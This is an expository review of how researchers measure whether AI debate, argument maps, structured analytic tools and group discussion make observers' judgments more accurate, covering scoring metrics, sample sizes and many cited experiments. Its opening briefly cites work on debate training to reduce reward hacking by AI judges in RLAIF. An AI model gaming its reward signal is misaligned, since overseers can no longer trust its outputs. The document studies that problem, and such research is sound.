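The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 on average for one who tosses a coin, and −1 for one who is always wrong. If a judge says "correct" every time, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, give a mathematical reason for treating the result as 0. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, chose the MCC to track whether an AI judge was getting worse during training, partly because it can reveal a judge who has become either too harsh or too lenient.

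Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1 to compare debate with open consultancy because judges tend to agree with a lone adviser. In one pairing, the judge agreed with the adviser every time. The judge's accuracy was 60.8% because the adviser was right that often, but its macro-F1 was only 0.378.

In a public forum discussion of the work, another debate researcher objected that macro-F1 is also biased, in favour of judges who divide their verdicts evenly. If half the proposals are correct, a judge who guesses at random and says "correct" half the time gets a macro-F1 of about 0.50, while one who guesses "correct" 90% of the time gets about 0.40. (The objector gave the second figure as 0.18, which is too low for the averaged formula, but the objection still holds.) Both judges have an average accuracy of 50% and an average MCC of zero. A debate could therefore raise judges' macro-F1 just by making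 them say "correct" less often, even if they became no better at telling which proposals are correct.

The researchers agreed and recalculated their results with Youden's J, the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. Like the MCC, it averages zero for random guessing. Debate kept its lead in all five pairings where they had found one, but the size of the lead still depended on the score. On one set of programming problems, debate led by 7.6 points in accuracy but by 14.3 points in balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's success rates on correct and wrong answers. Researchers could avoid much of this argument by publishing the four counts, so that anyone can calculate the score they prefer.

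### How many observers a test needs

Small experiments can easily miss a useful tool. Suppose the baseline group gets 50% right, the tool raises this to 60%, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of observers needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the effect. The required number of people grows quickly as the effect shrinks. To detect a rise from 50% to 55%, the researcher would need about 1,560 people per group.

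With 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, Carro and colleagues could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 points or more between the groups' final scores. The 9-point difference they found could easily be due to chance. Their before-and-after comparison is statistically stronger because it compares each person with themselves. Its result of 19 corrections against 4 mistakes is unlikely to be luck, but this comparison has no control group.

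The formula also assumes that every verdict is independent, but one person's verdicts may be related, because somebody who is gullible about one claim may be gullible about the next. Rahman and colleagues, for example, collected 896 sessions from only 68 people. If each observer judges ten debates and the verdicts of the same observer have a correlation of just 0.1, the researcher needs about 730 verdicts per group to learn as much as from 385 people who each judge one debate. The study also needs many different debates, because the researcher learns very little about debate in general if all 385 people read the same transcript.

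### Reading time and new questions

A tool that improves accuracy may still take too long to be worth using. The COVID-19 sessions took about 11 minutes per claim, which is a long time for somebody with fifty claims to check. Michael and colleagues accounted for time by deducting a small amount from their judges' scores for each extra round. If a judge had put 80% on the right answer, another round had to raise that to about 83% to offset the deduction. Debate did well against consultancy on this measure, with sessions about two-thirds as long. Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave their AI judges nearly all the benefit of a full debate, so a short version of the tool belongs among the baselines.

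A debate is easier to justify if readers can use what they learned on other questions. To test this, Carro and colleagues had 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer another on the same topic. For example, someone who had read about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial or a test flight. The 89 participants got 58.4% right, nearly the same as people asked about the question they had just seen debated. But the margin of error ran from 49% to 67%, so the result is also compatible with no benefit.

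The test was also fairly easy. The researchers told the debaters to argue consistently for or against the existence of supersonic aircraft, so a reader who learned that Concorde had carried passengers could answer both questions. To find out whether a tool makes people better judges in general, a researcher would have to take the tool away and test them on a subject none of the debates covered.

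## What experiments on argument maps have measured

Most experiments on argument maps measure how well students do on a reasoning test after learning to draw maps. Others score groups that build a map together, and a few test people who read a map somebody else made. These readers have mostly had to remember the arguments or say which side each one supports, and have rarely had to decide who is right.

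### Students who learn to draw maps

In *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) followed 105 first-year students at Princeton who took a 12-week seminar on argument mapping between 2013 and 2017. Each week the students worked in groups of two or three to turn passages of philosophy, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson's "A Defense of Abortion", into diagrams. They put claims in white boxes and grouped reasons under green brackets labelled "because" and objections under red brackets labelled "however". Homework took another five and a half hours a week, and the instructors commented on each student's maps.

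At the start and end of term, the students answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, as did 56 Princeton first-years who had not taken the seminar. On average, the seminar students got 2.6 more questions right the second time, and the comparison group got 0.5 more. The difference in improvement was 0.71 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 1.04. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average seminar student improved more than about three quarters of the comparison group did.

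Essays improved too. A grader who did not know who had taken the seminar marked 15 seminar essays and 44 from a parallel lecture course, and the seminar essays scored 0.87 standard deviations higher. The grading criteria included accuracy, which meant whether a student had stated a philosopher's argument correctly. A student could get full marks for describing Thomson's argument about abortion and still be wrong about the issue, if there is a right answer.

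Princeton's enrolment rules prevented random assignment, so Cullen and colleagues looked for comparison students among those who had wanted a place in the seminar but didn't get one. This helps make the groups comparable, but the seminar students still scored about 1.5 questions lower at the start, and people who start lower often improve more. Adjusting for starting scores reduced the seminar's advantage from 2.1 questions to 1.5.

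A bigger problem is that the comparison students took ordinary courses. Fifteen students who analyse arguments every week with three instructors in the room would probably improve even without diagrams. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the diagrams from that of the intensive teaching. They were already running laboratory experiments in which one group studied arguments as diagrams and another studied the same arguments as prose.

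The LSAT questions have right answers, so the seminar seems to have made people more accurate at working out what follows from a short passage or what would weaken it. But someone deciding whether California's emissions will rise also has to judge whether the claims they read are true.

Earlier results were larger but less reliable. The philosopher Tim van Gelder led the development of Reason!Able, an early mapping program, at the University of Melbourne. In *How to Improve Critical Thinking Using Educational Technology* (2001), he wrote that its users "appear to make dramatic gains". Charles Twardy tested a mapping course in 2004, also with an achievement test. *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning*, a later textbook chapter by Davies, Barnett and van Gelder, puts the gain from intensive mapping courses at about 0.8 standard deviations, more than twice its figure for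 a typical critical thinking course. A 2007 meta-analysis by Alvarez Ortiz found an advantage over other courses of about 0.6 at best.

Much of this evidence comes from the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, a multiple-choice test whose two versions share identical or barely altered questions. In some later studies, students took both this test and LSAT questions, and Cullen and colleagues report that the gains on the LSAT questions were only a third as large. Either the mapping courses taught something that raises scores on the California test in particular, or that test is a poor measure.

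Van den Braak, van Oostendorp and colleagues (2006), in *A critical review of argument visualization tools*, examined the experiments on four programs and found that few could support their conclusions:

- **Reason!Able.** Students took a test before and after a course, but most of the studies had no comparison group. The researchers instead compared the gains with what students were generally thought to gain at university. One study did include 32 students on a traditional course alongside 53 who used the software, but never compared the two groups directly.
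- **Questmap.** Thirty-three law students used the software in groups for a semester and 40 worked alone by conventional methods. The students chose their own group. The software users averaged 5.15 on a practice exam and the others 4.50, a difference that was not statistically significant.
- **Convince Me.** Ten students used the software and ten used pencil and paper. The software users' beliefs matched the structure of their arguments better, and this difference was significant, but the report did not say how the students had been divided.
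- **Belvedere.** Researchers randomly assigned 60 students, working in pairs, to organise evidence about an unsolved scientific problem as a graph, a table or plain text. Neither a later test nor the students' essays showed a significant difference.

Belvedere's was the only clearly sound experiment of the four, and it found no effect, but it was small and brief enough that it could easily have missed a modest one. Scores tended to be higher with the visual formats, and higher with the table than with the graph. Van den Braak and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that the tools help, since most results pointed that way. That is a generous reading, because studies without a proper comparison group tend to err in that direction.

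The Convince Me result also illustrates how a good measure of reasoning can miss accuracy. If someone believes that emissions will fall and draws a map of reasons why they will, their beliefs match the map. The software would count this as success even if emissions then rose.

### Analysts who had to find the right answer

Intelligence agencies care more about right answers than most teachers of critical thinking do, and they have paid for some of the better tests. In January 2017 IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, launched CREATE, a programme that funded four university-led teams to build software for structured group reasoning. BARD, built by a team at Monash University, is the closest of the four teams' tools to an argument map with numbers on it.

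Users of BARD draw a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is something that might be true and each arrow shows that one thing affects the probability of another. They then enter the probabilities, and the software calculates what the evidence implies. To explain a wet lawn, for example, a user would draw arrows to "wet lawn" from "rain" and "sprinkler". If the user then reports that it rained, the software lowers the probability that the sprinkler was on, an inference people often get wrong when working unaided. Each member of a small group works alone at first, then sees the others' work and revises.

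*Individuals vs. BARD* (2020) describes the main experiment. Researchers randomly divided 256 people into 25 teams with BARD and 58 individuals with Google's office software. The individuals also learned pen-and-paper methods for calculating probabilities. Both groups worked on three problems over five weeks, and markers gave points for correct probabilities and for specific observations that a sound explanation should include. The BARD teams did far better, leading by 1.6, 2.2 and 1.4 standard deviations of the individuals' scores on the three problems.

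These effects are very large, but the groups being compared differed in teamwork as well as software. The Monash researchers never tested BARD against groups that shared an ordinary document. Their best evidence that the diagrams matter comes from a separate experiment with people working alone, in which BARD users scored 0.8 standard deviations higher overall and 1.4 higher on answers to explicit questions alone. Dropouts are also a concern in the team experiment, because a team can still finish after losing two members, but an individual who leaves produces nothing. About half the participants had left by the end, and the last problem compared 21 teams with 23 individuals.

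The problems also suited the software. They included the relevant probabilities so that there would be an undisputed correct answer, and participants had to combine these numbers. In the argument over Diablo Canyon, people disagree about the numbers themselves, such as how fast demand will grow. BARD can combine a user's estimates correctly, but bad estimates will still produce a bad result.

IARPA had planned its own test of all four systems against a control group. The test relied on volunteers who received little compensation, and so many dropped out that the testing team stopped early without any usable data. This left the programme without its planned independent comparison. The Monash result comes from the people who built BARD.

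Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is a simpler technique that intelligence agencies already teach. The analyst makes a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, marks whether each piece is consistent with each hypothesis, and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. American and British government handbooks for analysts include ACH, but Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, noted that there was little evidence on whether such techniques work.

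Experiments on ACH have had disappointing results. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, gave a probability task to analysts who had just learned ACH and to others from the same cohort who had not. The ACH group judged the usefulness of each piece of information better, but its probabilities were less consistent with one another and slightly less accurate than those of the other analysts, who used no particular method. A later experiment with 227 participants used evidence of varying reliability, which is closer to real intelligence work, and found that ACH did not make people's probabilities more coherent.

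One likely reason is that the table omits how probable each hypothesis was to begin with. Suppose 5% of the ships on a route carry contraband, and smugglers take a detour 60% of the time and honest ships 10% of the time. A detour fits smuggling much better than honest trade, so an analyst who fills in every cell sensibly could still wrongly conclude that an honest ship on the detour is smuggling. Of every 1,000 ships, 30 are smugglers that take the detour and 95 are honest ships that do, so the chance that a ship on the detour is smuggling is only 24%.

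### Groups that build a map together

Mark Klein of MIT developed the Deliberatorium, a website where a large group builds one map of questions, possible answers, and arguments for and against each. Each post makes a single point, and each point should appear only once. In 2012 Klein and several colleagues tested it with supporters of Italy's Democratic Party, who were discussing how to reform the country's electoral law.

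According to Participedia's *Combined Application of Deliberatorium and Doparie in Italy* (2015), 640 people enrolled, and the researchers randomly divided them into four groups of 160 with similar demographics. Two groups used an argument map, and two used an ordinary discussion forum with a similar design. The discussion lasted three weeks. Only 373 people logged in, and 194 of them posted.

| Measure | Forum | Map |
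|---|---|---|
| Ideas proposed | 290 | 78 |
| Arguments per idea | Less than half as many as on the map | More than twice as many as in the forum |
| Ratings of other people's posts | Fewer | Significantly more |
| Retention of users | About the same | About the same |
| Moderators' time during the discussion | 3 hours | 42 hours |
| Time to organise the posts afterwards | 160 hours | None |
| Users' experience | More intuitive and fluid | Less intuitive and fluid |
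| Tone | Less respectful | More respectful |

The map took less work overall than the forum if someone wanted an organised record at the end. Otherwise, it took fourteen times as much of the moderators' time. The researchers had expected the extra effort of placing each post to drive people away, and were surprised by how many stayed. However, the participants knew they were in a study and may have been unusually patient.

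The map had more than twice as many arguments per idea, but the forum had 3.7 times as many ideas, so the forum may have contained more arguments in total. Whether a reader would prefer the map's 78 well-examined proposals to the forum's 290 thinly examined ones depends on whether the best proposal was among the 78. Moderators checked every post on the map and helped users fix faulty ones, but in the forum they only removed spam and abuse. The moderators' help on the map may explain some of the difference in arguments per idea.

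Klein's *The Medium is the Message* reports a later trial without moderators. More than 400 people in each condition, nearly all in Britain, discussed eight New York Times articles on subjects such as vaccine hesitancy and the conflict between India and Pakistan. Google software rated how rude or disrespectful each post was, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.19 in the forum and 0.14 on the map, and posts scoring above 0.3 were twice as common in the forum.

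Klein argues that people in a forum compete for attention as new posts push theirs out of sight, and that being extreme is a good way to get noticed. On a map, every point about a question stays in the same place, so people gain less from being extreme. This is plausible, but the format might also lower the scores directly, because a user who must submit a question, an answer or an argument has fewer chances to write a throwaway insult, whatever their mood. The rating software is also imperfect. In one of Klein's examples, it gave the sarcastic "I can see that you are a quote unquote expert" only 4 out of 100.

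Neither trial measured whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate. The Italian participants voted on which electoral law they preferred, a question with no correct answer. The researchers could also have asked them whether the existing law would give any coalition a majority in both houses at the next election, then checked their answers against the 2013 result. They could have put the same question to party supporters who had only read the finished map or the forum. Because the participants all supported the same party, the trial can't show how a map works between political opponents.

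### People who read what others have made

For the first experiment in *An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory and comprehension performance* (2013), Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart gave 131 first-year students in Ireland ten minutes to study 30 statements for and against the claim that computers can think. They randomly assigned each student to read the statements as either a map or ordinary text. The students then tried to recall the reasons and objections attached to particular statements, and afterwards said whether each of 12 statements supported or opposed the main claim.

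The map readers remembered more than the text readers. In a lecture hall, they scored an average of 8.0 out of 28, compared with 5.8 for the text readers. Among students who worked alone in a booth, the averages were 6.2 and 4.3. But on the 12 questions about which side a statement supported, the map readers averaged about 6.6 and the text readers between 7.1 and 7.4. That difference was not statistically significant, and guessing would have averaged 6.

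This result casts some doubt on the idea that maps help outsiders. A map's main purpose is to show which claims support which, and this one used colours and labels to do so. When relying on memory, students who had spent ten minutes with it could barely tell the two sides apart. Dwyer and colleagues suggest that the students were memorising for a test and lacked the time or training to understand the argument. A council member who reads a map the night before a vote may not have much more time or training, but can keep the map open while deciding.

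A second experiment used a new topic, whether aggression has biological causes, and tested recall immediately and a week later. The 286 students had 15 minutes with either 30 or 50 statements.

| Average recall, out of 24 | Text | Map |
|---|---|---|
| 30 statements, same day | 7.8 | 10.8 |
| 30 statements, a week later | 6.3 | 7.6 |
| 50 statements, same day | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| 50 statements, a week later | 3.9 | 4.1 |

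The map's advantage was clear on the same day but no longer statistically significant after a week. The second test was also missing 36 of the 77 students who had studied the large map and 25 of the 81 who had studied the large text. If the keener students returned, the large map's score a week later may be too high.

Both formats worked worse with 50 statements than with 30. The Society Library's Diablo Canyon map is more than a hundred times larger, so we can probably learn little from these results about how people would use it.

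In a third experiment, 136 students read an argument about gun rights and then filled in gaps in a map, filled in gaps in an indented outline, or wrote a summary. The mappers recalled 9.4 points out of 24, the outliners 7.8 and the summarisers 4.8. The mappers and outliners both did better than the summarisers, but did not differ significantly from each other. Dwyer and colleagues concluded that arranging the claims in a hierarchy probably mattered most. An outline does that without special software, so it is a sensible baseline for future tests.

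Another part of CREATE better tested the reader's ability to tell good arguments from bad. A University of Melbourne team built a platform called SWARM, where groups write and improve reports together. In the team's main study, *Improving Analytic Reasoning via Crowdsourcing and Structured Analytic Techniques* (2020), professional analysts produced much better-reasoned reports with the platform than with their usual methods, a difference of 1.37 standard deviations. A well-reasoned report can still reach a wrong conclusion, so the value of this result to a reader depends on how strongly good reasoning correlates with right answers.

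In *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023) measured how often people prefer the argument of the team with the more accurate answer. They collected 279 short written arguments from teams in the SWARM project who had worked on problems with known solutions, including syllogisms, probability puzzles and locating a photograph. They showed 218 online workers a problem with two of the arguments and asked which team had justified its answer better. When one team's answer was more accurate, the workers chose that team's argument 62.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. People with experience in teaching or research on logic and critical thinking chose it 74.4% of the time.

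So a reader's sense of which argument is better is some guide to which answer is right, and training seems to improve that sense. But the readers could see the problem and may sometimes have solved it themselves, without learning anything from the argument. A group that saw the problems without arguments would have shown how often this happened. The readers also compared short pieces of prose, about 160 words on average, so the result is not evidence about maps in particular.

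Marcoci and colleagues had an answer key, written arguments and people willing to read them, which is almost everything a full observer test needs. If they had also asked each reader to answer the problem before and after reading, and had given some readers a map of the same argument, they could have measured whether the map made readers' answers more accurate.

People have also used SWARM to advise governments. According to IARPA, about 100 researchers from eight Australian universities used it for three weeks in 2020 to compare ways of relaxing COVID-19 restrictions. Their report, "Roadmap to Recovery", went to the health minister and the chief medical officer at the end of April. Both needed accurate beliefs about what each policy would do, but research on SWARM had mostly measured how well its reports were argued.

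*Charting the field* (Chang, Lin and Hwang, 2025) reviewed 45 studies of argument visualisation in higher education. Fifteen studies measured outcomes with achievement tests, nine with maps that students reproduced, and seven with essays. The other 14 used a mixture of measures such as surveys, interviews and tests. Thirty-four of the studies were quasi-experiments, which generally do not assign people at random, and 26 had fewer than 50 participants. None of the review's outcome categories is a reader's verdict on the disputed question.

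The review covers only higher education, and Chang and colleagues searched for studies in February 2024, so it would have missed trials with jurors or council members and anything published later. Within those limits, it clearly shows that university researchers, who teach and mark students, measure what a teacher wants to know.

### Why readers can understand a map and still be wrong

Someone who understands an argument better doesn't necessarily judge it better, as a small map of the Diablo Canyon question shows. Suppose five boxes bear on whether California's emissions will rise after the plant closes. Four contain weak evidence that they won't, each 1.2 times as likely to turn up if emissions won't rise as if they will. The fifth contains strong evidence that they will, five times as likely to turn up if emissions will rise as if they won't.

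A reader who starts at 50% and weighs all five independent pieces correctly should end at about 71% for a rise. The one piece for a rise multiplies the odds by 5, and each of the four against it divides them by 1.2, which leaves odds of about 2.4 to 1. But a reader who counts the boxes on the map will see four against one and expect no rise, even if they could pass any test on what each box contains and where it belongs.

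The mapmaker could try to fix this by marking how strong each link is. The software that Cullen and colleagues used lets people draw thicker lines for stronger reasons, and BARD attaches probabilities. But someone still has to choose the thickness or probability, and in a real dispute people are often arguing about that choice. This is one of Scott Alexander's objections to argument maps, and recall and comprehension tests can't resolve it.

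Links between the boxes also matter. If all four weak pieces of evidence come from the same forecast and add nothing to one another, they should count as one piece, and the chance of a rise goes up to about 81%. A map that gives each piece its own box hides this unless it also shows the shared source.

Davies and colleagues think that maps should reduce the habit of counting arguments. They say that students who read a debate as prose often count the mistakes and decide that the side with more of them is wrong. A map separates the reasons, so a reader can ignore the bad ones and concentrate on the strongest. If they are right, readers of the five-box map should do better than readers of the same five points in a list. This would be easy to test by asking each reader for a verdict.

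Missing evidence is harder for the reader to deal with. If the mapmaker never finds the fifth piece of evidence, a reader who weighs the other four perfectly will put the chance of a rise at about 33%. Their estimate will have moved in the wrong direction even though they understood the whole map. A neat diagram may make the gap harder to suspect because it looks finished.

A mapmaker who favors one side can produce the same result without leaving anything out, by splitting one argument into four boxes, putting the other side's best point three levels down, or wording the main claim so that doubts about it look like quibbles. They may do this unintentionally. Participedia raises the possibility that the Deliberatorium's moderators let their own views affect where they put other people's posts on a controversial subject.

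Better recall would make such a map more persuasive, because readers would remember more of what the mapmaker wanted them to see. To measure the effect, a researcher could ask a supporter and an opponent of the plant to map the same documents, then give each map to a different random group of readers. The researcher could then compare how far the two groups' probability estimates were from the eventual answer and from each other.

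## Group discussion: effects on those who take part and those who look on

People talk through most disagreements without ever making a map of them. Psychologists have spent decades testing whether talking makes people more accurate, usually by asking a group for a joint answer and comparing it with the answers its members gave alone. The groups nearly always agree, because the researchers ask them to, but whether they agree on the right answer depends heavily on the question.

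### Puzzles with an answer somebody can prove

In the usual form of the Wason selection task, people see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to pick the cards that must be turned over to check the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". Most people choose the A alone, or the A and the 4. The right answer is the A and the 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 4 could.

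Moshman and Geil (1998) gave the task to 143 undergraduates, of whom 32 worked alone and the rest formed 20 groups of five or six. Only 9% of the individuals solved it, compared with 75% of the groups. If 9% of students can solve the task alone, only about four groups in ten will include such a student, so some groups seem to have found an answer that no member would have found alone. But 9% of 32 is about three people, so the true rate could easily be higher. At 20%, about seven groups in ten would include such a student, which would explain nearly all of the groups' success. The gains were smaller but still large in later experiments, from 9% to 50% in Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) and from 20% to 63% in Mercier and colleagues (2016).

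Agreement is good evidence in these groups because a member who sees the answer can prove it. Everyone at the table can check a point like "Suppose there's an A behind the 7", no matter who makes it or how many people disagree, and the wrong answers have no such argument to support them. *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Koriat, 2015) describes related experiments by Trouche and colleagues, in which groups tended to adopt the right answer to a reasoning problem if any member had it, even when the members with the wrong answer were more confident. Many people also switched to the right answer when the researchers just gave them an argument against their own, which suggests that a good enough argument can also persuade an observer who never met the group.

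Whether a proof convinces a group still depends on who is in it. Koriat lists conditions that Laughlin and Ellis set out in 1986. The member with the solution must understand it and be able and willing to explain it, and the others must know enough to accept it. An engineer's proof that a reactor can survive a certain earthquake might settle the matter among engineers but leave a city council with little to judge by except how sure the engineer sounds.

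### More confident and no more accurate

In *Interaction with others increases decision confidence* (Heath and Gonzalez, 1995), people discussed predictions about upcoming sports games with others and then made a final choice alone. The discussions made them more confident but no more accurate, and no better at telling which of their predictions were likely to be right. In a separate study of how much risk to take in various dilemmas, even people whose partners all disagreed with them often kept both their choice and their confidence.

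Heath and Gonzalez suggest that people use such conversations to build a case for their own choice rather than to collect information. In their third study, people became more confident after building a case entirely by themselves, which supports this explanation. The tournament debaters who came to believe their assigned side after 15 minutes of preparation may have been doing much the same.

If explaining your own view inflates confidence, asking about the other person's view might do less harm. Minson (2011) reported some evidence for this in pairs who estimated quantities. People who asked what their partner's estimate was based on yielded to it more, and gained more accuracy, than people who explained their own. Discussion also improved the pairs' joint estimates more than exchanging numbers did. But working with somebody can make people too sure of the result. According to the Association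 for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One*, people who had worked in pairs made too little use of outside estimates, and would have been significantly more accurate if they had yielded to those estimates.

Koriat's own experiments show that discussion can also make people less accurate. Forty pairs of students judged which of two irregular lines was longer on each of 16 items, first separately and then together. Koriat had chosen half of the items because most people get them wrong. Working alone, the students were right 82% of the time on the ordinary items and 33% on the misleading ones. Discussion made the pairs significantly more accurate on the ordinary items and significantly less accurate on the misleading ones, but their confidence rose on both. When a pair jointly gave a wrong answer to a misleading item, the members' average confidence was 80%, up from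 72% when they had answered alone.

Another 40 pairs showed the same pattern on true-or-false questions about geography. One misleading statement was "Lima, Peru is west of Miami, Florida". Lima is further east, but the statement sounds true because South America seems to lie directly below North America. Across all the questions, discussion made no clear difference to accuracy in either experiment. Accuracy went from 57.7% to 57.2% for the lines and from 64.4% to 66.2% for geography. With a different mix of questions, discussion could have appeared to help or to harm.

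A simple count shows how these results fit with the card puzzle. Take 100 pairs, and suppose that both members start out right in 10 pairs, both start out wrong in 50, and the members disagree in the other 40. Counting individuals, 30% are right. If the pairs who already agree keep their answer, as all of Koriat's pairs did with the lines, then everything depends on who wins the 40 disagreements:

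- If the right answer wins half of them, 30 pairs end up right, so discussion has changed nothing.
- If the person who is right can prove it and always wins, 50 pairs end up right.
- If the more confident person tends to win, and the wrong answer inspires more confidence, the right answer might win only 15 of the 40. Then 25 pairs end up right.

So discussion makes such pairs more accurate when the person who is right wins more than half of the disagreements. In the card puzzle, that person has a large advantage because they can prove their answer. In Koriat's experiments, the more confident member won 58% of the disagreements about lines and 65% of those about geography. The more confident member was usually right on ordinary questions but, if anything, more often wrong on misleading ones.

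Whether California's emissions will rise after Diablo Canyon closes mixes both kinds of question. The debaters can prove some things to each other, such as that a forecast contains an arithmetic error or that a report doesn't say what somebody claimed. How fast demand will grow is more like a sports prediction. An observer should give more weight to the debaters' agreement about the arithmetic than to their agreement about demand, especially if both debaters find the same wrong answer tempting. Minson studied long-term dance partners, who shared a tendency to overestimate the scores they would get, and found that working together did not make their estimates more accurate.

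### Why a few small groups can beat a crowd

People usually can't prove a numerical estimate, but they can give reasons for it. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment on such estimates with the audience at a 2015 TEDx event in Buenos Aires. The 5,180 participants had 20 seconds to write down an answer to each of eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower in metres. They then formed groups of five and had one minute to reach a consensus on each of four of the questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

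The average of just four groups' consensus answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first guesses, even though averaging many guesses is already a good method because high and low guesses cancel out. The 1,400 people were the members of the 280 groups that handed in complete answers, so the groups and the crowd contained the same people. A second chance to think doesn't explain the gain, because when people answered again without having discussed a question, the error of their average fell by less than 3%.

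Averaging can cancel only the errors that differ from person to person. Suppose people's guesses for the height of the Eiffel Tower average 250 metres, when the true height is 330. The average of a crowd of thousands will still be 80 metres too low. Suppose discussion then moves the typical group to 290 metres, with the groups scattered around that figure by about 40 metres. Averaging four groups halves the scatter to 20 metres but leaves the shared error of 40, so the result will typically be off by about 45 metres (√(40² + 20²)) instead of 80.

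The real groups behaved roughly like this. Their consensus answers were less biased than the average of their members' first guesses, although the evidence for this reduction was fairly weak (p = 0.03). Navajas and colleagues also tried seven simple rules for combining five guesses, such as taking the middle one or following the most confident person, and the groups did better than all of them. In a laboratory repeat with 100 students, participants rated "We shared arguments and reasoned together" as the best description of what they had done. People can't always report accurately how they reached a decision, but these ratings and the failure of the simple rules together suggest that sharing reasons contributed to the groups' answers.

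A single group's consensus answer was no better than the average of five independent first guesses, and two groups' answers were no better than the average of ten. The advantage appeared with three or more groups, because discussion had made answers more alike within each group but more different between groups. An outside observer could rely on each group to have corrected some of its members' mistakes, then average the groups' answers to cancel out mistakes that differed between them. If the organisers had kept everyone talking until the whole auditorium agreed, they would probably have lost the benefit of averaging, as happens with copies of a language model when discussion makes their errors more alike.

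By the same reasoning, an evaluator who wants to know about California's emissions would do better to run the Diablo Canyon evening four times with different people and compare the results than to run it once and push for agreement. Carro and colleagues draw on this research to justify judging AI debates with panels of only three or four people.

### A panel that writes for other voters

Political questions rarely have a known right answer, so researchers often ask participants what they thought of the discussion. Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues, in *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, ran an unusually careful experiment of this kind in 2017. They randomly assigned several hundred constituents of two US senators to discuss immigration reform online, to think through the same videos and policy choices alone, or simply to have access to the information. Discussion had almost twice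 the overall effect of thinking alone. That is good evidence that talking adds something to reading and reflection, but the overall effect combined dozens of survey questions about satisfaction, emotions and civic attitudes as well as knowledge. It was also measured only in the people who took part.

The Citizens' Initiative Review, which Oregon has adopted into law, is meant to inform voters who don't take part in it. When a proposed law is on the ballot, organisers randomly select 20 to 24 registered voters, balanced to resemble the electorate. The panel spends four or five days questioning supporters, opponents and independent experts. It then writes one page with its main factual findings and the strongest accurate arguments on each side, which the state prints in the pamphlet it mails to every registered voter. The panel members have to agree on what other voters should know, but not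 on how to vote.

Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge*, combined survey experiments on 13 of these reviews, held between 2010 and 2018 in Oregon and four other states. In the last month before each election, researchers randomly chose which voters would see the panel's page. All the voters judged whether claims about the measure were true or false and said how confident they were. The combined data cover 10,872 voters and 82 claims. Among people who read the page, the share of correct answers was about 10 percentage points higher than among those who didn't, and the share of wrong answers was about 8 points lower.

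This is close to a full test of observer accuracy, with random assignment, an answer key and readers who took no part in the discussion. The average effect was small, at 0.18 standard deviations, but it appeared for 12 of the 13 ballot measures and was about the same for Democrats and Republicans. Of the 69 claims with enough answers, readers did significantly better on 33 and significantly worse on three. After a correction for the number of tests, 21 of the improvements and none of the declines remained significant.

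The size of the benefit depends on the comparison group, and some voters in that group had seen nothing. A fairer comparison covered six measures. Voters who read only the panel's page got 50% of answers right, and voters who read only the state's official guide got 44%. For a partly different set of measures, voters who read both got 60% right, compared with 49% for those who read only the guide, but they also had more to read.

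These comparisons can't show that the panel's deliberation made the page useful. An experienced journalist might have written an equally good page, but the experiments didn't test one. Readers with more faith in ordinary people's ability to talk through problems learned somewhat more, so part of the effect may come from knowing who wrote the page. The true-or-false test is also a limited measure of good judgment. If the page states the fact a question asks about, the question partly tests whether people read the page and believed it. Voters also need to predict what a law would do, and a reader could get every fact right and still predict badly.

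### When a false claim goes unanswered

Unlike the panel's readers, who get a finished page, audiences often watch the argument itself, and a speaker may be spreading falsehoods. Scientists invited to debate such a speaker have to decide whether appearing would do more harm than good. Schmid and Betsch (2019), in *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions*, tested this in six experiments, most about vaccination and one about climate change. Participants heard or read a discussion, presented like a radio show, in which a speaker attacked the scientific view and a defender either replied or did not.

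When nobody replied, the audience became less favourable to vaccination and less willing to get vaccinated. A reply from the defender reduced the damage but did not completely undo it. Giving the facts about the topic helped, and so did pointing out the speaker's rhetorical tricks, such as demanding that a vaccine be perfectly safe. Schmid and Betsch found no evidence that using both methods worked better than using one. They also found no evidence that replying backfired, even among US conservatives. However, according to Singal, they called public debate "only one building block" in the fight against misinformation.

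Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, then tested other ways to protect an audience. They invented a disease, dysomeria, so that nobody would already have an opinion about it, told participants that health authorities recommended a vaccine, and showed them a mock television discussion. Across three experiments with 887 people, they varied whether three defenders faced three deniers or five faced one. Outnumbering the denier made no detectable difference, even when all the guests spoke. It did help to warn participants briefly before the programme that giving two sides equal time can make the evidence look evenly balanced when it isn't.

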